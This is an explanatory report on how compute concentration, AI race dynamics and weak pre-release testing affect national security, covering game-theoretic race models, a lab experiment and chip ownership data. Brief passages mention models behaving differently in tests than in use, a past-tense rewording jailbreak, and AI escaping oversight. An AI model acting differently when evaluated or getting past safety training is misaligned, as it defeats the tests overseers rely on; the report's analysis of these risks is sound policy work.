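# How compute concentration, rivalry between states and weak testing of frontier AI affect national security

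## What the conditions of AI development are and why security officials study them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, analyse scientific papers and increasingly carry out long tasks by operating other programs. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Much of the writing about their dangers concerns what the models can do, such as help someone design a pathogen or break into a computer network. The conditions of AI development, by contrast, are the circumstances in which the companies work, including how fast they feel they must move, how well they test their models and who owns the computers they use. Security officials study these conditions because they affect the risk of many kinds of accident and misuse at once, including kinds that nobody has predicted.

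### How computing power becomes capability

According to *Converging Risks* (2026), a study by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, a frontier model depends on algorithms, data and computing power. Computing power, or "compute", mostly means specialised chips in large data centres.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes how computation gives a model its abilities. A model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the network learns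 general patterns of language, code and images. The developer then refines the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and connects it to tools such as a web browser.

Compute also matters once a model is in use. Many recent models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and taking more steps uses more compute but gives better results on hard problems. A company with more chips can therefore train larger models and also let them work longer on each problem. This makes regulation harder, because some regulators use a threshold of training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, and developers can now improve a model in ways that the threshold does not capture.

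Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Few organisations can afford this. About 65% of the notable models produced in 2024 came from the United States and 24% from China. Some developers own their data centres and others rent capacity from cloud companies.

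Companies that follow the leading developers can spend less by using distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, and it works even when the teacher's owner keeps the weights secret. If a company publishes the weights (an open-weight model), anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model directly. But distillation requires an existing teacher, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself. Scarce compute therefore holds back a company that wants to lead much more than one that is content to stay some way behind.

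### What developers and governments test before release

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They run benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and evaluations for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. They also use red teams, whose members act as adversaries and try to make the model misbehave. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, which sets out how the company will handle serious risks. Many of these frameworks contain "if-then" commitments. For example, a company may commit to tightening security, restricting access and monitoring use if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Most of this is voluntary, although the EU and California require some disclosure. The company also decides how much remaining risk is acceptable, and there is no established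 way for anyone else to validate that decision before release.

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says the new agreements cover tests before and after public release, and that developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then see what a model could do for someone who got around its refusals. The Decoder's *US government now has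 pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, by the time it signed these agreements. Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute.

All of these testers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap, meaning that results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. This is partly because a test can measure something narrower than its name suggests. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a high score on virology questions does not show that a model can help a user carry out harmful biological work. A low score does not show that a model is safe either, since the danger may appear only when somebody connects it to tools. The gap is also there because models increasingly behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Red teams miss weaknesses too. Researchers have got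 past safety training just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense.

A further problem is that a check just before public release comes too late to prevent an accident during internal deployment, when a developer uses the model inside the company. Internal deployment can start long before release. Leading companies have internal models more capable than the ones they sell, and outsiders know little about how the companies use or safeguard them.

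### The CNAS framework

In *Catalyzing Crisis* (June 2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, set out a framework for thinking about AI catastrophes. They sorted earlier research into four dimensions of safety: the new capabilities that AI brings, technical failures within AI systems, the integration of AI into complex systems such as financial markets or nuclear command, and the conditions under which companies develop AI. They chose this approach because they considered it too hard to forecast which catastrophes were most likely, since so much depends on where people use the technology. They list five issues under the conditions of development.

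Competitive pressure comes from other companies and from other countries. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one, and a government may hesitate to impose safety rules if it believes rival governments will not. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the push for military AI against China and other adversaries rests on unsubstantiated presumptions and leaves technologists, rather than legislatures, to decide how much risk the public should bear. This criticism seems fair, but it is mostly about whether the race is justified, and a company that wrongly believes it is in a race will still cut its testing short.

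CNAS uses "deficient safety cultures" to mean, roughly, organisations whose habits do not put safety first. Two older theories differ on how much good safety habits can achieve. Normal accident theory holds that we should expect serious accidents wherever the parts of a system interact in complex ways and failures spread faster than operators can diagnose them. High-reliability theory, which grew out of studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, holds that an organisation can run dangerous systems safely if it tests rigorously, learns from near misses and lets the people closest to a problem stop work. The Federation of American Scientists draws on both theories and doubts that high-reliability habits will survive rapid innovation, competition and fragmented oversight.

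Underinvestment in safety research is a familiar kind of market failure, because the company pays for the research while much of the harm it would prevent falls on other people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* puts the number of AI safety researchers worldwide at about 1,100. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI, had called for hundreds of thousands of people to work on AI safety and biosafety.

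Social resilience is a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. It depends on things outside AI companies, such as hospital contingency plans and power grid security. Jackson (2026), writing for the research organisation RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience belongs at the core of a competitive national AI strategy.

The last issue is the loss of engineering memory, which CNAS lists as "engineering memory life cycles". Engineers who have lived through a failure tend to leave wide safety margins. Their successors, who have only seen the design succeed, trim those margins until something breaks. AI developers may also have the opposite problem, because the technology changes so quickly that a lesson about one generation of models can be out of date before anyone has written it down.

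CNAS expects these issues to do the most damage when they combine with each other and with problems from the other three dimensions. It also considers AI catastrophes disproportionately likely to originate in China.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

CNAS wants officials to distinguish between "catastrophic" and "existential" when they talk about AI, though people often use the words interchangeably. Its definitions depend on how well a state can respond. An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response, and its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state's ability to respond and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

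The case for concentrating on catastrophes is that they are less speculative and the capabilities behind them are closer to being available. Many are also variants of dangers security agencies already plan for, such as nuclear escalation, biological attack or financial collapse. Because the term is defined by state capacity, the same event can be a catastrophe in a poorly prepared country and a disaster in a well-prepared one, which is partly why social resilience is on the list.

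Other work defines a catastrophe by the number of deaths, so figures from different sources are hard to compare. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which presents a survey on AI and national security by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths. In that survey, 40% of respondents put the chance of AI causing one by 2050 at 5% or more. The IST threshold is much higher than the CNAS one, which a severe financial collapse could meet without killing anyone directly.

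### Why later work adds compute

The concentration of compute is not among the five issues, but later work covers it more, partly because training costs have risen. When training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, independent scientists cannot repeat the work to check it, and the choices of a few companies matter a great deal. The same few models support services in healthcare, finance and education. Bengio and colleagues call this a single point of failure, since one fault can spread to every service built on the model.

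Compute is also unusually practical for states to act on because it is physical, whereas someone can carry algorithms out of a country on a memory stick. A government can count chips, refuse to export them or guard the data centres that hold them, and an enemy can bomb those data centres.

How much weight compute security deserves depends on what one expects of AI. The Federation of American Scientists finds that people who think AI may escape human control tend to give compute and data-centre security high priority. People who regard AI as a powerful but normal technology, like electricity, worry more about how institutions adopt it. The argument about shared points of failure applies in both cases.

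### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

To relate these conditions to risk, the Federation uses a formula that is common in American security agencies:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors who might cause harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses in technology or institutions that let a threat cause harm. Consequence is the harm that follows. Because risk is the product of these three terms, a large cut in any one reduces the overall risk. Vaccination against polio made populations far less vulnerable and so sharply reduced the risk, although the virus still exists.

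Suppose a company has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and learns that a rival will release a similar one next month. Competitive pressure leads it to release early, so criminals get the tool before defenders have repaired their systems, which raises the threat. The company has a weak safety culture and few safety researchers, and nobody there remembers an earlier mishap, so a gap in the model's safeguards goes unnoticed, which raises vulnerability. Criminals use the gap to attack the data centres that run the model, on which hospitals and banks in several countries also depend. These services all fail together because compute is concentrated, and stay down for longer because social resilience is poor, so both conditions raise the consequence. Because the three factors multiply, doubling each would make the risk eight times as large.

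The eight is only illustrative. The Federation calls the formula a heuristic and warns that its terms are not independent, since attackers adapt to defences and one harm can provoke another. With highly autonomous AI, threat and vulnerability can even merge, because a weakness in a system's oversight may turn the system itself into the threat. Some conditions also fit under more than one heading. Concentrated compute, for example, makes a failure worse but also leaves a government with fewer companies to inspect.

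In 2024 CNAS judged that AI was not yet significantly changing catastrophic risk in any one domain, at least not in obvious ways, and saw this as a chance to act early. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. At the end of that year AI agents could reliably finish some software tasks that take a programmer half an hour, and by late 2026 the strongest models often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

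## Why a race leads to less caution: the models and a laboratory experiment

Competitive pressure is one of the five conditions on the CNAS list. Theorists treat it as a development race in which being first brings a large reward and taking care slows a competitor down. A model of such a race specifies what each competitor can choose and what it stands to gain or lose. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no competitor would want to change alone. Most of the numbers are illustrative, so these models cannot be used to estimate how likely an AI disaster is. They are more useful for working out which features of a race make rational competitors careless, though their results differ on this in ways that matter for policy.

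### A leader and a follower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a short, often-cited model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

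A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Going just below that level gives the follower an expected value of about s − Δ, because its project succeeds with that probability and a disaster is worth nothing. If the follower stays behind instead, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. So the follower leaves the leader alone only if

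s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

This simplifies to es ≤ Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the safety of the top team.

With e = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, the leader chooses s = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower would then get a payoff of 0.2 from either undercutting or staying behind, so it has no reason to undercut. If the leader chose a safer 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4 and get a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 from staying behind. The leader stays at 0.4 because it expects the follower to undercut any higher level.

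The chance of disaster for other values is as follows.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

The race is safer when the lead is longer, because the follower would have to take a bigger risk to overtake, and when enmity is lower, because the follower has less to gain. When the teams are level, disaster is certain in the model at any enmity above zero, since each team can always win by being slightly less careful than the other. This extreme result comes from assuming that the higher score always wins. If chance also played a part, giving up a little safety would only slightly improve a team's chance of winning, and level teams would usually keep some precautions.

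Measures that hold back a hostile state lengthen the lead, but they may also make the rivalry more bitter, which could cancel the benefit. In the formula, if Δ rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while e rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance of disaster stays at 60%.

### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is high, skill mostly decides who wins. When it is low, a team can gain a lot by skimping on precautions. They then compare three situations, which differ in how much the teams know. For e = 0.5 and μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

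| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken. Adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five. At μ = 5, with the same enmity, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

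More surprisingly, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability are always at least as safe as teams that know more. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other parameter values. In the table, knowing everyone's is safer, but at e = 1 and μ = 2 it gives a two-team risk of 42%, compared with 33% when each team knows only its own.

The teams in this model choose their level of safety once and at the same time, so they can learn only how close the contest is. They cannot find out whether a rival has slowed down, or respond if it has. Openness has different effects in models where competitors watch each other over time, so this result does not show that governments should keep AI companies from learning about each other.

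### Spending on speed or on safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but slows the firm down. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

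Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that this could explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up.

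The effect of extra resources on the risk of disaster reverses at the same critical size. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but where there are few competitors, firms with more to spend can buy more safety as well as more speed. Restricting their computing power could therefore raise the risk of disaster, even though it would delay AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. A merger may make the developers more careful, but this conflicts with the worry about single points of failure, because more hospitals and banks would then depend on whatever the merged company builds.

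### A disaster that everyone shares

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a risk, however terrible, would not frighten competitors into waiting if the disaster would strike everyone regardless of who caused it.

Two rivals are each able to deploy AGI. Let V be its value and π the probability that it is safe. If it is unsafe, each side suffers a loss of D. Deployment costs the leader I, and the follower receives a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are

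Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player rushes to deploy once leading is worth more than following. The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when the player compares them. What remains is the threshold

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The dividing line for deployment does not depend on the size of the disaster. Suppose that the winner takes everything (S = 0), the AI has an even chance of being safe (π = 0.5), deployment costs 10 and each side would lose 100 in a disaster. Each player will deploy as soon as AGI is worth more than 20. Yet deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if AGI is worth more than 120, because the leader has only an even chance of gaining that value and faces an expected disaster loss of 50 on top of the deployment cost of 10.

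Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". If the loss from the disaster is 1,000 rather than 100, the upper threshold rises to 1,020 and the lower one stays at 20. A worse disaster therefore enlarges the region in which players deploy against their own interest.

In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race because a state that refrains from a first strike can expect the peace to continue. The worse a nuclear war would be, the more reason each side has to hold back. In the AGI race, a player that refrains still suffers if its rival's system goes wrong.

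The race gets worse if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Each then believes that following would leave the job to someone more likely to cause a disaster, so a higher D becomes a reason to hurry. In the example above, if a player believes that its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 45%, the threshold for deployment falls from 20 to 10. With D at 200, it falls to zero.

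Tan proposes two ways of changing the payoffs. The first is for a regulator to make the leader post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed without independent safety certification. The collateral would have to equal 2D to produce the cautious choice that is best for both players together. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, but smaller sums would still help. The second is to guarantee the loser part of the prize, and in the example about 45% would be enough. Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would serve as a warning and stop the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before.

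### Firms that can slow down and watch each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about severe risk. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g, expressed as a fraction of the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any time, permanently ending both firms' profits. The danger stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold.

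Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In "racing", both firms always go at full speed. In "pacing", a leader may wait for its rival, and two firms that are level with the threshold advance no faster than safety does. Which pattern can last depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes during a race:

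- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either pattern can be an equilibrium.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the firms get if both race instead of both pacing. When the hazard is below this limit, racing is worth the danger for the two firms jointly. The upper limit is the extra growth one firm gets by racing when its rival races too. It is higher because a firm that slows down alone loses ground. When the hazard is above the upper limit, a leader does better by slowing down for a while, whatever its rival does.

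In the middle range, the firms have a coordination problem, because each is better off in a slow race but neither can bring one about alone. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Two level firms would each receive 0.40 per unit of initial profit rate if both pace, compared with about 0.34 if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets slightly less than if it had raced from the start. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said something similar at Davos in January 2026, answering "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too.

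A severe hazard can end a race, but only if it takes effect before safety falls too far behind. After that, waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of danger and lost growth, so the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Bengio and colleagues found that leading companies have internal models that outsiders know little about. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that stops pacing can then race unobserved and build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest workable delay is about 0.6 of the time a racing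 firm needs to gain one unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.6, it is less than 0.1 of that time. Embedded evaluators who report on internal progress would shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to such disclosure.

Openness does not always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race ends at a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, or if each firm suspects that the other will never stop, both may continue until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Speeding up the news further removes this problem.

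### Why the models disagree about deterrence

The two models differ mainly in what happens when a competitor holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys at that same moment, and its AI is just as likely to be safe, so holding back does not reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on how far the more advanced firm has outrun safety, so a leader that pauses lowers the danger for everyone until its rival catches up. The rival can also see the pause and respond to it, whereas Tan's game ends as soon as somebody deploys.

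The rewards also differ. The follower in Tan's model gets roughly nothing from a successful AGI, while both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn profits throughout, so each always has something to lose.

The Armstrong model helps to separate these assumptions. There too, a disaster hits every team and one team wins the race, but a worse disaster makes the teams more careful. Suppose that a team values its own success at 100, a rival's at 50 and a disaster at 0. The loss of 50 from a rival's win is half the distance between the best and worst outcomes, so e is 0.5. If a disaster is worth −100 instead, the same loss is only a quarter of the distance, and e is 0.25. With Δ at 0.2, the chance of disaster then falls from 60% to 20%. The size of the disaster matters in this model because the follower can overtake only by making a disaster more likely. In Tan's basic model, it drops out of the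 calculation because the danger is the same whoever deploys.

Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. The players in that model decide before the race begins, while those in Tan's model are already racing and take their rival's acceleration as given.

Today's AI companies look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms. They release one model after another, earn money throughout and study each other's products. A government that expects a single decisive deployment, after which second place is worthless, is closer to Tan's player, even if that expectation is wrong. Persuading officials that their country could survive coming second might therefore increase caution as much as persuading them that the risk is large.

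### How much of the speed comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the forces that make competing labs go too fast. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule limits every lab to the share of compute for capability research that would be best for the labs jointly, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%.

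Two forces explain the gap. One is the contest for commercial leadership, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A lab that speeds up endangers all three labs but counts only its own share of the added danger. Gan removes these forces from the model one at a time. When the labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk. When that chance is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap.

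These figures depend on the order in which Gan removes the two forces, because the forces reinforce each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the high-risk case and 44% in the low-risk case. When Gan removes the contest second, it accounts for much less of the gap, only about 19% in the low-risk case.

The averages are the better guide, but they still depend heavily on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of any lab. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. If labs hurry for some other reason, such as a founder's ambition or pressure from investors, the model's value for the strength of the contest includes that effect too.

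The comparison of policies is more informative than the percentages. Making every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety, five times the baseline, lowers the racing risk only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs keep racing. Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals slow down only partly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible commitment by one firm leads others to slow down, but Gan gives more reason to doubt that the effect would be large.

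In Gan's model the race also slows to the coordinated pace if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. This is compatible with the Armstrong model, where teams with equal capability are the most dangerous. Those teams can still get ahead by cutting safety, while under instant publication no lab can get ahead, however fast it goes. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it would also hand the findings to foreign rivals.

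### An experiment with 338 participants

All of these results concern competitors who calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how ordinary people behave in a race. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform, and their main analysis covers 338, with an average age of about 28. Participants played in pairs, with each person acting as a company competing for "technological supremacy".

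In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

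Only a player who won or tied could suffer a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, a winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine would face a 40% chance of losing everything. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

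The payoff formulas in the paper show how strong the temptation was. These are the average points a player would earn if both players made the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 60% and 90%, two Safe players do far better than two Unsafe ones, and a player who can count on a Safe rival should also be Safe. But a player facing a rival who is always Unsafe earns slightly more by being Unsafe too, even at 90%. This is the same kind of coordination problem as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

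Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The coordination problem may be part of the explanation, since it exists at both risk levels. But when the researchers analysed strategies that respond to the rival's last move, they found that the incentives favour a more cautious strategy at 90%, and the participants did not play more cautiously at that level.

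The researchers added the 10% group, where players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. In a simple comparison of averages, this group differs significantly from each of the others, but the difference is no longer significant in regressions that account for nationality and other characteristics. The groups differed in nationality, with 69% of the 10% group coming from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

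After the planned tests failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. In the clearest one, players who had just chosen Safe and were in an average position in the race had about 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later.

The evidence on the effect of falling behind, from which the paper takes its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind chose Unsafe more often. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048) in the full regression that includes a player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) in the one that omits it. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate is in the opposite direction. A simpler regression, which does not separate these situations,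 also links being ahead with slightly more Unsafe play.

Even the finding about opponents is tentative. The researchers had planned to use a type of regression that allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe play than others. In that regression, the effect of the opponent's last move is much smaller and just misses significance (p = 0.057), so part of the pattern may come from differences between pairs rather than from one player reacting to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal. Their model of a population in which people copy successful strategies reproduces the broad pattern across the three groups, but the best fit requires a lot of random behaviour.

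### From the game to rival states

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition makes people reckless. Showing that would require some participants to play the same game alone.

The experiment also leaves out the shared harm that makes an AI disaster so hard to avoid. In the game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk and won or tied. The loser keeps its earnings, so at high risk it can make sense to stay slightly behind on purpose. A state that falls behind in AI would still be harmed if its rival's system caused a global catastrophe. Tan's claim that people disregard the size of a shared disaster therefore remains untested. The similar behaviour at 60% and 90% does not support it, because the risk in the experiment was private.

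The players were also very unlike governments. They had two minutes for each decision, had at most a few pounds at stake and could not negotiate. They had perfect information about each other's choices, which no intelligence service has. A government decides through ministries, advisers and sometimes a legislature, any of which may slow it down. But officials may fear defeat much more than somebody playing for £2 does. These differences work in opposite directions, so the experiment could either overstate or understate how readily states would abandon precautions.

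The tendency to match an opponent probably carries over best from the laboratory to governments. Researchers find similar behaviour in many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each is tempted not to. If officials respond in the same way, a government's beliefs about a rival's most recent shortcut could affect its own precautions more than any estimate of the overall danger. A false report of a shortcut could then do as much damage as a true one.

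An experiment closer to a race between two states would make the disaster hit both players and delay telling each player what the other had done. It could also use officials as participants. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to test whether these can stop players from copying each other's Unsafe choices before this becomes a habit.

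## Who holds the computing power, and the 2026 strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from a few cloud companies, some of which build competing AI models. Models of an AI race usually overlook this and give each competitor its own supply of computing power. A government that wants to supervise or protect the hardware has to find out separately who owns the chips, who runs AI models on them and where the data centres are.

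### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These five companies are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

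Epoch converts chips of different makes into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 so that it can add them up. It divides each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPU v7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. By this measure, chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Peak speed is only a rough guide to a chip's performance in real work.

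Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from chipmakers' reported sales and assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. A large minority of the chips falls into the category "Other", which includes smaller AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and projects that governments support but companies mostly own. The count also includes chips not yet in use, because they can take months to install. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025.

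The ownership count leaves out chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates these at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to roughly 8%, and adding the highest figure, to about 12%. Neither percentage includes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad.

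The ownership figures are also going out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the chips sold during 2026 will have more computing power than all those in the count combined, and the hyperscalers' share could have risen or fallen.

### Who uses them and where they are

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates of the compute that five leading American developers had at their disposal in December 2025, whoever owned it:

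| Developer | Median estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own data centres |

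The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Google owned far more compute than OpenAI rented, but it also leases some of its chips to other companies and uses others for search and advertising.

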